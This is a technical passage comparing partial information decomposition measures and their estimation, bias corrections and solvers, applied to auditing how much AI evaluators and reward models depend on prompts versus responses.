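BROJA and related measures compare two sources by how well each predicts the score over many exchanges. Other measures calculate redundancy for each outcome, meaning each combination of prompt, response and score, and then take the average. These can give negative atoms. Still others use altered versions of the data that keep only some of the relationships between the variables or replace one source with an artificial copy.

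A single evaluator shows how much the results differ. It accepts an answer only if the request is permitted (X) and the answer is correct (Y). X and Y are independent and each is true half the time, so the verdict T is the logical AND of two fair bits. As in the earlier code example, each source alone carries 0.311 bits about the verdict, and the two together carry 0.811 bits. In practice, correctness depends on the question, so an auditor who records it as a feature of the response has already included part of the comparison with the prompt in Y.

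### Information and misinformation in a single outcome

On a single occasion, the information that a source value x carries about the outcome t is

i(x;t) = log₂ [p(t|x) / p(t)].

The value for a single outcome can be negative, although the average over all outcomes, which is the mutual information, cannot. The evaluator rejects three answers in four. A forbidden request raises the probability of rejection from 3/4 to 1, which gives 0.415 bits. A permitted request lowers it to 1/2. If the evaluator then rejects the answer because it is wrong, the request made the actual verdict less likely and gives −0.585 bits. Researchers call this *misinformation*. Finn and Lizier (2018) point out in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* that the word does not imply any intention to mislead, and that a source value that sometimes misleads is still helpful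 on average.

Finn and Lizier also give an example of what an average can hide, adapted here for evaluators. A judge accepts an exchange if it finds a tick and rejects it if it finds a cross. Each exchange contains exactly one mark, which is equally likely to be in the prompt or in the response. The source with the mark determines the verdict, and the other provides no information. They conclude that there can be no redundancy, which leaves half a bit unique to each source and no synergy. BROJA gives half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, because over many exchanges the prompt and the response have the same relationship to the verdict. Finn and Lizier's answer suits an audit better here, since the judge never has to combine the two sources.

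### Common change in surprisal

Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, calculates an overlap for each outcome:

c = i(x;t) + i(y;t) − i(x,y;t).

This is the interaction information for a single outcome, so its sign can have more than one cause. Ince therefore counts c only when it has the same sign as all three terms on the right, and otherwise sets it to zero. The redundancy is the average of the resulting values over all outcomes. Ince calculates it from the *maximum-entropy distribution*, the least structured distribution with the same relationship between each pair of variables as the data. This removes any interaction that involves all three variables at once, such as an exclusive-or.

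For the AND evaluator, the maximum-entropy distribution is the same as the data distribution. If the request is forbidden and the answer is wrong, each source alone gives 0.415 bits, and so do the two together, so the overlap is 0.415 bits. If only one condition fails, one source makes rejection more likely and the other makes it less likely, so no overlap is counted. If the evaluator accepts, each source gives 1 bit and together they give 2 bits, so there is no overlap. Only the first case contributes, and it occurs a quarter of the time, so the redundancy is 0.104 bits.

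Ince defends the measure by extending the bets that BROJA is based on. Suppose a filter blocks an exchange if the prompt or the response contains a banned word. Half of the exchanges contain none, a quarter have one only in the prompt, and a quarter have one only in the response. Alice sees the prompt, Bob sees the response, and each guesses whether the filter blocked the exchange. Their best strategy is to guess "blocked" only when they see a banned word. Alice may set the stakes, and she doubles them whenever she sees a banned word. She wins those rounds and Bob loses them. When only the response contains a banned word, Bob wins and Alice loses. This happens equally often, but the stakes are half as high, so Alice earns more overall.

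Ince concludes that Alice has unique information. His measure gives 0.311 bits unique to each source and no redundancy, whereas BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and no unique information. However, Bob would have the same advantage if he set the stakes, so the game shows that the two sources are informative on different occasions, not that the prompt is the better predictor. The dispute is over whether being informative on different occasions counts as unique information.

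Negative atoms appear when one source misleads and the other does not. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to any response that contains code, whatever the prompt. Half of the responses contain code, and their prompts all request it. One in five of the other prompts also requests code. The response determines the score, so every version of PID with non-negative atoms gives 0.61 bits of redundancy, 0.39 bits unique to the response, and no synergy. Ince's measure gives 0.77 bits of redundancy, which is more than the 0.61 bits of information the prompt carries about the score. The prompt's unique information is therefore −0.16 bits, and synergy is 0.16 bits.

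The negative amount comes from cases where the prompt requests code but the response contains none, so the prompt suggests a high score when the score is low. Ince argues that mutual information is an average of positive and negative terms, so its parts can be negative even though the total can't. On this view, monotonicity is the wrong requirement. The argument is coherent, but an auditor would still find 0.16 bits of synergy in a reward model that ignores its prompt.

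The measure can also give an oddly low redundancy when a target consists of two unrelated parts. *Partial Information Decomposition*, the documentation for the dit software package, combines one fully shared bit with an independent AND. The shared bit alone has 1 bit of redundancy and the AND alone has 0.104 bits, but together they have only 0.811 bits.

### Specificity and ambiguity

Finn and Lizier avoid negative quantities at the start by splitting the information for each outcome into two parts:

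i(x;t) = h(x) − h(x|t).

The first part, *specificity*, is log₂ 1/p(x), the surprise of seeing this source value. The second, *ambiguity*, is log₂ 1/p(x|t), the surprise of seeing it when you already know the verdict. Neither can be negative. For each outcome, Finn and Lizier take the smaller of the two sources' specificities and subtract the smaller of their ambiguities. The redundancy is the average of these differences.

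In the AND evaluator, every source value has a probability of 1/2, so the smaller specificity is always 1 bit. When the evaluator accepts, both source values are certain and the ambiguity is zero. When it rejects, at least one condition has failed. Each condition fails in 2/3 of rejections, so the smaller ambiguity is 0.585 bits. Redundancy is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.585 = 0.561 bits. Each source carries 0.311 bits, so each has −0.25 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.75 bits.

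Finn and Lizier's measure takes the smaller of two amounts, so it is open to the objection critics made to Williams and Beer's measure, that two source values can be equally surprising but provide different information. In the two-bit copy example, where the reward model adds 2 points for a science prompt and 1 point for a tidy layout, Finn and Lizier's measure also gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

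### Shared exclusions

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, define redundancy through a statement that either source could confirm. If the sources have the values x and y, the statement is "X is x, or Y is y, or both". Someone who knows either value knows that it is true. Conversely, anything that follows from each value separately also follows from the statement. Makkeh and colleagues argue that it therefore contains exactly the information the two values share. The redundancy for the outcome is the information in this statement:

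log₂ [p(t | X = x or Y = y) / p(t)].

The name *shared exclusions* refers to the possibilities that the statement rules out, which are the ones that both values rule out.

The shared information can be negative for the evaluator that obeys the requested length, which is an exclusive-or. Suppose the prompt asks for a short answer and the longer response is second, so the evaluator chooses the first response. The shared statement is "the prompt asks for a short answer, or the longer response is second". Of the four equally likely combinations of request and position, this statement excludes only the request for a long answer with the longer response first, where the evaluator would also have chosen the first response. In the three remaining combinations, the evaluator chooses the first response once and the second response twice, so the statement lowers the probability of the actual choice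 from 1/2 to 1/3.

The statement has therefore lowered the probability of the actual choice from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂ (2/3) = −0.585 bits. The other three outcomes give the same value by symmetry. Neither source alone carries any information about the choice, and the two together carry 1 bit, so

U_X = 0 − (−0.585) = 0.585 bits

U_Y = 0 − (−0.585) = 0.585 bits

S = 1 − 0 − 0 + (−0.585) = 0.415 bits.

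The prompt thus has 0.585 bits of unique information about a choice that it cannot predict at all on its own.

Makkeh and colleagues defend this result by separating informative and misinformative parts, as Finn and Lizier do. The redundancy is 0.415 bits of information minus 1 bit of misinformation. Each part is non-negative and satisfies monotonicity, and only their difference violates these conditions. Someone who knew only the shared statement would be more likely to guess wrong. Learning the request itself brings the odds back to even, and the prompt's unique information measures that correction.

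The average needs more care, because a person who kept receiving misleading statements would learn to guess the opposite of what they suggest. Makkeh and colleagues therefore imagine a channel that sends any true statement of the form "X is this or Y is that", including statements with one false half. The exclusive-or has 12 combinations of an outcome and a true statement about it. The best guess is right in the 8 cases where one half is false and wrong in the 4 where both halves are true. The channel is useful overall, but only those 4 cases count toward shared information.

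This account of misinformation is consistent, but it doesn't give an auditor what the phrase "unique to the prompt" suggests. The problem is worse when we compare the obedient evaluator with the one that always picks the longer response. The prompt alone carries no information about either evaluator's preference labels. Only the measures of Makkeh and colleagues and of Finn and Lizier can disagree with the others about such labels. The table gives their results in bits.

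| Measure | Evaluator | Redundancy | Unique to prompt | Unique to responses | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makkeh and colleagues | Obeys the instruction | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Makkeh and colleagues | Always picks the longer response | 0.415 | −0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Finn and Lizier | Obeys the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finn and Lizier | Always picks the longer response | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

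Under either measure, the two evaluators have the same synergy and the same response-unique information, although one depends entirely on the prompt and the other ignores it. They differ only in redundancy and in the prompt's unique information. The sum of the prompt's unique information and the synergy is 1 bit for the obedient evaluator and zero for the other, but this sum is the conditional mutual information I(P;L|Q), which can be calculated without a decomposition.

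Ince's measure avoids this problem. If the prompt is independent of the label, i(x;t) is zero for every outcome, so the measure counts no overlap and the redundancy is zero.

### Constraints on the relationships between variables

The dependency-constraint measure of James and colleagues, from *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, starts with a model of the data that leaves out the relationships between variables and then adds them one pair at a time. At each stage, the model is the maximum-entropy distribution with the relationships added so far. The prompt's unique information is the smallest increase in the total information about the verdict that results from adding the relationship between prompt and verdict. For the AND evaluator, there are four starting points:

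| Relationships already in the model | Information before | Information after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Prompt and response | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Response and verdict | 0.311 | 0.541 | 0.230 |
| Both of these | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |

The prompt's unique information is the smallest increase, 0.230 bits. Redundancy is 0.311 − 0.230, which gives 0.082 bits when calculated from the unrounded values, and synergy is 0.270 bits. In the third row, the prompt and the response are related only through the verdict. Each is then a noisy sign of the verdict, so the prompt adds less information than it would alone.

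Unlike BROJA, this measure takes account of how the sources are related in the data. In the earlier example of two features with independent errors, it gives 0.320 bits of redundancy, 0.211 bits unique to each feature and no synergy, whereas BROJA gives 0.211 bits of synergy.

Van Santen and colleagues prove that the constraint measure's redundancy always lies between the lower limit and BROJA's value. They also compared the measures on 800 random distributions, scaling redundancy from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper limit. The constraint measure's median was between 0.13 and 0.23, while BROJA's was 1.00 when all the variables had two values and 0.63 when they had three. The constraint measure therefore usually gives less synergy than BROJA.

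Niu and Quinn's information-geometric measure also compares the data with simpler distributions. It treats each probability distribution as a point in a space and uses a divergence to measure how far apart two points are. Synergy is the divergence between the data and the closest point on a curve through two reference points, one where the verdict depends only on the prompt and one where it depends only on the response. Among the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, it is the only one that both guarantees non-negative atoms for two sources and is differentiable everywhere with respect to the probabilities.

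The original definition requires every combination of prompt, response and verdict to have nonzero probability, so it does not cover the AND evaluator, which never accepts a forbidden request. Van Santen and colleagues also find that the definition's redundancy can be higher or lower than BROJA's, so an auditor can't know in advance whether it is more cautious than BROJA.

### Replacing a source with an artificial copy

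Lyu and colleagues replace the prompt with a copy X′ that keeps its relationship to the score but has no other connection with the response:

p(x′,y|t) = p(x′|t) p(y|t).

The prompt's unique information is what this copy adds for someone who knows the response, I(X′;T|Y), and the redundancy is I(X′;Y). Liardi and colleagues describe the approach as inspired by Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions. In a crossed design, the auditor intervenes by giving the evaluator a new prompt and recording a new verdict. This calculation instead draws a new prompt to fit a verdict that the evaluator has already given, so it cannot show how the evaluator would have reacted to a different prompt.

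The result for the AND evaluator is the same as under the constraint measure. The artificial copy creates the situation in the third row of the table above, where the verdict is the only link between the sources.

The definition's weakness appears when the sources are identical. Suppose every response is in the language of its prompt, half of the exchanges are in English and half in French, and a noisy judge gives a high score to 90% of the English exchanges and 10% of the French ones. Each source carries 0.531 bits about the score, all of which should be redundant because the sources are the same bit. But the artificial copy depends on the noisy score, so it matches the language of the response only 82% of the time, and the definition gives a redundancy of 0.320 bits. It also assigns each source 0.211 bits of unique information, although the sources are identical, and gives a synergy of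 −0.211 bits.

Lyu and colleagues present their formula as the first to satisfy all the requirements for two sources. Their version of monotonicity omits the equality condition, under which redundancy stays the same if an added source determines one already included. Liardi and colleagues list this condition separately and find that the formula violates it.

### The measures compared

The first three columns of numbers in the table below give the atoms for the AND evaluator, in bits. The last two give results for the test from the start of the report, which uses two reward models. The first model rewards English and the requested length, and the second rewards a science prompt and a tidy layout. Synergy should be 1 bit for the first model and zero for the second.

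| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy | Synergy, requested length | Synergy, tidy layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| James and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 1 | 0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 1 | 0 |
| Ince | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 1 | 0 |
| Makkeh and colleagues | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Finn and Lizier | 0.561 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

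Four of the measures pass the test. Finn and Lizier's measure and shared exclusions each give the same synergy for both reward models, so they don't show the difference that PID was supposed to reveal.

Even the measures that pass the test disagree about the AND evaluator. Under BROJA, neither the permission nor the correctness of the answer has any unique information, while under the constraint measure each has 0.230 bits. An outcome-by-outcome comparison shows where the three pointwise measures differ:

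| Request | Answer | Verdict | Ince | Makkeh and colleagues | Finn and Lizier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Wrong | Reject | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Forbidden | Correct | Reject | 0 | −0.170 | 0.415 |
| Permitted | Wrong | Reject | 0 | −0.170 | 0.415 |
| Permitted | Correct | Accept | 0 | 0.415 | 1 |

Ince's measure and Finn and Lizier's measure agree only when both conditions fail, so that either source alone predicts the rejection with certainty. When the evaluator accepts, Ince finds no overlap because each source contributes 1 bit to a total of 2 bits. Finn and Lizier count the whole bit as shared because the two source values are equally surprising and both are certain once the verdict is known.

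### Why no measure meets every requirement

Some requirements contradict each other, so no formula can satisfy them all. The best-known conflict arises in the earlier example with three sources, the *exclusive-or source copy*, in which the target contains two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or. An auditor whose sources are the requested length and the actual length could run into it by adding a third, such as a checker's note on whether they match.

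Liardi and colleagues trace the contradiction to five assumptions: self-redundancy, symmetry, non-negative atoms for three or more sources, zero redundancy in a copy of two independent sources, and invariance under relabelling. The last assumption matters because the target contains three bits but is a relabelled copy of any two of them. The proof does not require monotonicity. All 19 measures are invariant under relabelling, so each must violate zero redundancy for independent copies or non-negative atoms for three sources, unless it is defined only for two sources.

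Ince gives another example that does not involve copies. The sources are three independent fair bits, and the target consists of the exclusive-or of the first two and the exclusive-or of the last two. No single source provides any information about the target, and each pair provides 1 bit. Ince argues that the three pairs provide different information, which would total 3 bits. The target holds only 2, so on this argument the atom for all three sources together must be −1 bit. Lyu and colleagues prove that with more than three sources, no decomposition based on the redundancy lattice can be consistent for every subset of the sources.

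Merging the two responses into one source avoids all of these conflicts, but the *target chain rule*, which lets redundancy about two outputs be added up one output at a time, still causes one. Mutual information obeys a similar rule, and Liardi and colleagues note that many researchers regarded the target chain rule as the "holy grail" of PID requirements. In 2026 they proved that it conflicts with self-redundancy, symmetry and monotonicity even with only two sources. Matthias and colleagues reached the same result independently.

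The earlier counterexample has a natural version for a judge that reports which length the prompt requested and whether the response matches it. The total redundancy is 1 bit if we start with the match and 0 bits if we start with the request.

Shared exclusions avoids the contradiction by violating monotonicity. If we start with the match, the redundancy is −0.585 bits about the match, then 1 bit about the request once the match is known. If we start with the request, it is 0.415 bits about the request, then zero about the match once the request is known. Both orders total 0.415 bits. But this requires the response to share 0.415 bits about the request, even though it carries no information about the request. Mutual information avoids the problem because it involves only one source at a time, whereas redundancy depends on what two sources have in common, and learning part of the target can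 change that.

Liardi and colleagues used an automatic theorem prover to find which of 20 requirements can hold together, given the known theorems. For two sources, keeping self-redundancy, symmetry and monotonicity means giving up only the target chain rule. The other 19 requirements have no known conflict, yet even BROJA meets only 16. Either a better measure is possible or there are undiscovered conflicts.

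### Which requirements matter for an audit

When the two responses are presented in random order and the preference label has no position bias, the auditor only has to avoid the shared-exclusions measure and Finn and Lizier's measure, because both can give nonzero redundancy when one source carries no information about the target.

Non-negative atoms matter when the target is a score. An audit has to report how much of the score depends on the prompt, and auditors cannot use a negative amount for this. Liardi and colleagues consider non-negativity essential if an atom is meant to be an amount of information that somebody could transmit or use. Negative atoms make sense if the aim is to study how individual outcomes mislead. In Van Santen and colleagues' random distributions, the three pointwise measures gave a negative atom in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the kind of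 distribution.

The equality condition in monotonicity also matters, because prompts and responses often contain the same clue. A measure that violates it, such as Lyu and colleagues', can attribute unique information to a response that only repeats the prompt. In practice, a measure should also be continuous, because an auditor estimates probabilities from a limited sample, and a small error in them should not cause a jump in the atoms. Ince conjectured that common change in surprisal is continuous, but Liardi and colleagues find that it is not.

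Other requirements matter less. Grouping the responses into a single source leaves only two sources, the prompt and the responses, so guarantees for three or more are unnecessary. An audit with one output does not need the target chain rule. If a judge returns separate scores for accuracy and style, the auditor can decompose each score or treat the pair as one target, but the results will not necessarily add up. Differentiability is useful mainly for training a model on the atoms.

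BROJA and the constraint measure both meet the requirements that matter for a score. BROJA's atoms also add up when a score consists of independent parts, which the constraint measure does not guarantee. The constraint measure accounts for how prompts and responses are related, and it never gives more synergy than BROJA. A sensible audit would report both, along with the limits that hold for every version of PID with non-negative atoms. An auditor who wants a single figure would do best to choose the measure before seeing the results, because the AND evaluator's synergy is 0.270 bits under the constraint measure and 0.5 bits under BROJA.

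## Estimation from discrete data

The examples so far have used known probabilities. An auditor of a real evaluator has a limited number of judgements and must estimate the probabilities from them. The simplest method, the *plug-in* estimate, puts the observed frequencies into the formulas as if they were the true probabilities. This usually makes the sources look more informative than they are, and the bias is largest for synergy.

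### Why observed frequencies inflate synergy

Suppose a judge ignores everything it reads and tosses a fair coin, so every atom is zero. An auditor sorts the prompts into 20 categories and the response pairs into another 20, then collects 1,000 labels, an average of 2.5 for each of the 400 combinations. If a combination has only two labels, they agree half of the time, and when they do, the plug-in estimate treats the judge's choice as certain. Across many combinations, these coincidences produce a false estimate of synergy, as if the judge's choice depended on the particular combination of prompt and responses. The response-only estimate is much less prone to this error because each category of pairs has about 50 labels.

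For large samples, the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low by about (m − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of samples and m is the number of possible outcomes. Mutual information is H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B). If A has a possible values and B has b, the three errors combine into an upward bias of about

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The label has two values, so the bias is 399/1,386 = 0.29 bits in I(P,Q;L) and 19/1,386 = 0.014 bits in I(Q;L). The synergy of a shuffled label is the difference between the two, so about 0.27 bits of synergy are spurious, nearly as much as the half-obedient evaluator's true synergy of 0.311 bits.

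The formula assumes many labels per combination, so it underestimates the bias here. Averaging over all possible label counts for a combination gives a bias of about 0.35 bits in the joint term for the coin-tossing judge.

The bias also depends on the evaluator. If an evaluator always picks the longer response, and the categories of pairs record that response's position, all the labels in a combination agree and the plug-in estimate has no bias. An auditor who compares two evaluators on the same number of labels may therefore find more synergy in the erratic one only because its labels are less consistent.

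Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied this problem for PID by simulating the activity of pairs of neurons with known atoms and comparing the estimates with the true values. If the target has S values, each source has R, and there are N samples, the bias in synergy grows in proportion to S × R² / N, but the bias in redundancy grows no faster than S × R / N. Redundancy is less biased because, under the measures they tested, it depends only on how each source relates to the target, while synergy also depends on how often each combination of values of the target and both sources occurs. The pattern held for BROJA, MMI and Williams and Beer's measure.

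The effect was also large in three sets of real recordings from mice and a monkey. Uncorrected synergy exceeded the corrected value by about 60%, 200% and 800%, while redundancy hardly changed. In two of the three sets, synergy would have wrongly appeared greater than redundancy without the correction.

The direction of BROJA's bias has been observed empirically but not proved. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so random errors in the frequencies lower its estimate on average. Makkeh and Theis (2018) show in *Optimizing Bivariate Partial Information Decomposition* that BROJA's atoms are neither convex nor concave, so the same argument does not determine the sign of their bias.

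### Correcting the bias

An auditor could subtract the bias the formula predicts, but the formula is least accurate when labels are scarce. Lorenz and colleagues tested two corrections that estimate the bias from the data.

*Quadratic extrapolation* recalculates the atoms from random halves and quarters of the data, fits a quadratic in 1/N to the results, and extrapolates to an infinite sample. *Shuffle subtraction* randomly reassigns the labels among all the judgements, which destroys any real information about them. Any synergy that remains must be bias, so the method subtracts its average over many shuffles from the original estimate.

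Shuffle subtraction works well for the coin-tossing judge, whose shuffled labels behave like its real ones. It fails for the evaluator that always picks the longer response. The plug-in synergy is correctly zero, but the shuffled labels behave like coin tosses and give about 0.33 bits, so the corrected synergy is −0.33 bits. Extrapolation correctly gives zero, because the plug-in estimate is also zero in every half and quarter of the data.

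In the simulations, shuffle subtraction usually left the synergy estimate slightly too low, and extrapolation left it slightly too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore recommend a weighted average of the two, with more weight on extrapolation when the sources carry a lot of information. With 512 samples, the corrected estimates stayed accurate for up to six categories per variable, compared with two for the plug-in estimate. The method is heuristic, and they don't guarantee whether the remaining error will be positive or negative.

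Both basic corrections worked well when

N > 4 × S × R².

An audit with 20 categories of prompts, 20 of response pairs and a binary label needs more than 3,200 labels. An auditor with only 1,000 labels should use at most 11 categories for each source. But when there are fewer categories, one such as "questions about history" may combine prompts that call for opposite choices.

Shrinking all the atoms by the same factor is unsafe. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) proposed a correction for Gaussian data. According to Lorenz and colleagues, it assumes that union information has the same proportional bias as the total, and in their simulations it left errors as large as 30% to 40% of the true total. They correct the synergy and the mutual informations separately, then calculate the other atoms from the usual equations so that the atoms still add up correctly.

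Brain activity recorded before people saw an image was also used to test the corrections, because its true synergy about the image is zero. The plug-in estimate of synergy was above zero, and the corrections removed the excess. An auditor can run a similar check by showing a judge the same prompt every time while keeping the original prompt categories in the data. The judge never sees the original prompts, so any synergy that remains after correction is an error.

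### Shuffling labels within each pair

Shuffling can also test whether an evaluator uses the prompt, provided the auditor shuffles labels only among judgements of the same response pair, shown in the same order. This breaks any link between prompt and label but preserves how often each response wins, so I(Q;L) does not change. For the evaluator that always picks the longer response, this shuffle changes no labels, so the false correction of −0.33 bits disappears.

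The auditor might shuffle 999 times and count how many shuffles give at least as much synergy as the real data. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by 1,000. If 4 shuffles reach the observed synergy, the p-value is 0.005, so synergy this large would be rare for an evaluator that ignored the prompt. With enough data, even a slight effect of the prompt will give a small p-value, so a small p-value does not mean that the synergy is large.

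The test needs several judgements in each combination of pair and prompt category. If every prompt is its own category and the judge gives one verdict under each, the plug-in estimate treats every verdict as certain. Shuffling within the pair then leaves the synergy unchanged. With many prompts, a judge that chooses by coin toss would appear to have nearly 1 bit of synergy. Repeated verdicts or the judge's own probabilities can fix this, but more prompts cannot.

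### An audit based on the evaluator's own probabilities

An auditor can calculate the entropy of a reward model's label without sampling any labels, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward gap between two responses into a choice probability. In a crossed design, where the same pair of responses appears with different prompts, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the response pairs and K prompts for each pair, including prompts under which different responses should win.
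2. Score both responses under each prompt, and subtract the second score from the first to get the reward gap g.
3. Turn each gap into the probability of choosing the first response, f = 1 / (1 + e^−g).
4. For each pair, average f over the K prompts to get w, and calculate the entropy h(w).
5. Calculate h(f) under each prompt, and average these K entropies.
6. Subtract the average in step 5 from h(w). The result is the pair's synergy, and 1 − h(w) is its response-unique information.
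7. Average both quantities over all the pairs.

Suppose the gaps for one pair under four prompts are 3, 2, 1 and −2. The probabilities are 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 and 0.119, and their average w is 0.671. The entropy h(w) is 0.914 bits, and the average of the four entropies is 0.542 bits. The pair therefore has 0.914 − 0.542 = 0.372 bits of synergy and 1 − 0.914 = 0.086 bits of response-unique information. One presentation order is enough for a reward model, because swapping the responses changes f to 1 − f, which has the same entropy.

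With an AI judge, the auditor can use the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next token, rescale them to sum to 1, and average over both orders. This is harder if the judge writes an explanation first, because the probabilities then depend on the explanation. The auditor then has to run the judge several times under each prompt and count its verdicts, which brings back some of the sampling bias. With ten runs per prompt, the estimate of h(f) is too low by about 0.07 bits when both verdicts are common, and the estimate of synergy is too high by nearly the same amount.

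### Too few prompts hide synergy

Using probabilities removes the noise in the labels but not the effect of choosing only a few prompts. This effect works in the opposite direction. The half-obedient evaluator follows only the instruction "be long". If the auditor draws four prompts at random for each pair, the result depends on how many of them say "be long":

| Prompts that say "be long" | Probability | Synergy in bits |
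|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.294 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 |

The average is 0.241 bits instead of 0.311. The missing 0.070 bits appear as response-unique information, which rises from 0.189 to 0.259 bits, so the evaluator seems to neglect the prompt more than it does. The error shrinks as K grows:

| Prompts per pair | Half-obedient evaluator | Obedient evaluator |
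|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.241 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.279 | 0.902 |
| 16 | 0.296 | 0.953 |
| No limit | 0.311 | 1 |

The estimates are too low because w is the average of the same prompts that the auditor compares with it. A small sample understates a variance for the same reason, and the usual correction, multiplying by K/(K − 1), also works fairly well here. It raises the two results for four prompts to 0.322 and 1.041 bits, which are slightly too high. If the auditor knows which differences between prompts matter, it is better to balance the prompts by design. Two prompts of each kind give exactly 0.311 bits.

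Adding more pairs helps only if they come with new prompts. If all the pairs share the same four random prompts, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four give the same instruction. The synergy is then zero, however many pairs the auditor tests.

### Intervals that resample prompts

The same problem affects the margin of error. If an auditor tests 200 pairs under the same 50 prompts, the resulting 10,000 choice probabilities are not independent, since one oddly worded prompt can affect all 200 pairs. An interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

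To get a 95% interval for the synergy, the auditor should resample whole prompts. The auditor draws 50 prompts from the original 50 with replacement, keeps all the results for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the synergy. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated values. If the claim is about response pairs in general and not only these 200, the auditor should also resample the pairs, keeping together those that came from the same original prompt.

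Repeated prompts make each resample less varied than the original set of K prompts, which lowers synergy by roughly another factor of (K − 1)/K. The reduction is only 2% with 50 prompts but 25% with four, and the interval may then lie mostly below the estimate. Four prompts are also too few to show how much the result would change with a different selection.

### The scale of the reward gap

The results in bits also depend on how the auditor converts score gaps into probabilities. The table shows the results for the earlier pair, with gaps of 3, 2, 1 and −2, after multiplying every gap by the same number. In the last row, the higher score always wins, regardless of the size of the gap.

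| Gaps multiplied by | Unique to the responses | Synergy | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.134 | 0.830 |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.372 | 0.542 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.653 | 0.203 |
| Higher score always wins | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0 |

The synergy varies sixfold, although the model ranks the two responses the same way throughout. Larger gaps make the choices less random, so the sources account for more of the variation in them.

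Dividing the synergy by the total information helps in this example, where the share stays between 79% and 82%, but it does not always help. The earlier model with gaps of 3 under "be long" and 1 under "be short" has 0.072 bits of synergy, or 16% of the total. Halving its gaps gives 0.035 bits (19%), doubling them gives 0.055 bits (8%), and the higher-score rule gives zero. The synergy rises and then falls as the gaps grow, so an auditor can't assume that a larger scale will increase it.

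For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a multiplier of 1 gives the probabilities used in training. But a developer may rescale the scores afterwards, and a model may be more confident than its accuracy justifies. An auditor can adjust for both by fitting the multiplier to human preferences that were not used in training, so that responses with an 80% predicted chance of winning win about 80% of the time. An AI judge's *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, raises the same issue. At a temperature of zero, the judge always gives its more likely verdict, as in the last row of the table.

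The higher-score rule is the best basis for comparing different reward models because it needs no scale. But it counts a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 5, so tiny fluctuations between two equally good responses can count as full reversals. Also reporting the result on the model's own scale would reveal this, since small gaps contribute almost nothing there.

### Computing BROJA

None of this requires a PID solver, because the atoms of a shuffled preference label are ordinary mutual informations. An auditor needs one to apply BROJA to a score, or to a label with ties or prompt-dependent position bias. With X for the prompt, Y for the response and T for the score, finding BROJA's lowest total, I*, means choosing the joint distribution q that minimises

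Σ q(x,y,t) log₂ [q(x,y,t) / q(x,y)],

subject to three conditions: summing q over responses gives p(x,t), summing it over prompts gives p(y,t), and no probability is negative. The sum is minus the entropy of the score once both sources are known. It differs from the total information only by H(T), which is fixed.

This is a *convex program*, so any local minimum is also the global one. Optimization is difficult at the edge of the allowed region, where some probabilities are zero. In the earlier code example, the only free variable is a, the probability of a low score when the prompt requests code and the response contains it. It can range from 0 to 1/4. The data have a = 0 and the minimum is at a = 1/4, so both are on the edge. At a = 0 the curve is infinitely steep, so a method that follows the slope cannot start from the data.

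With 20 categories of prompts, 20 of responses and five score levels, there are up to 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 such free quantities, and general-purpose software can be slow or fail to converge. *Computing the Unique Information* (Banerjee, Rauh and Montúfar, 2017) tested the solver in dit, a Python package for discrete information theory that offers many of the PID measures. The solver failed to converge on 14 of 100 random distributions and became extremely slow when the target had more than five values.

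Their own algorithm alternates between two steps. It starts with a guess at the joint distribution of prompts and responses. For each score, it finds the distribution closest to that guess that has the required marginals, then averages these distributions to get the next guess. If the first guess gives every combination a positive probability, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the global minimum, and a stopping rule limits the remaining error. On a copy of two independent ten-valued sources, it took about 15 milliseconds with a quick stopping rule and 9 seconds with a rigorous one. A standard Matlab optimiser took about 8 minutes and was less accurate.

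Makkeh, Theis and Vicente (2018), in *BROJA-2PID*, rewrote the problem as a *cone program*, a form in which specialised solvers can handle the logarithms. Such a solver also works on a second problem, and the difference between the two values, the *duality gap*, limits how far the answer can be from the true minimum and so shows whether it is reliable. In tests on random distributions with up to 18 values per variable, the solver reached the minimum at least 99% of the time, though the largest cases could take tens of minutes. When it failed, it usually still returned four atoms, with a very large duality gap as the only warning, so an auditor should check the gap every time.

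In a direct comparison, the cone program was faster with up to 12 values per variable, and the alternating algorithm was faster with 13 to 17. These timings are from 2018 and may not hold for newer solvers such as Clarabel, a cone solver available through the Python package CVXPY. Solvers return tiny positive numbers where the true atom is zero, so an auditor who counts nonzero atoms has to set a threshold and report it.

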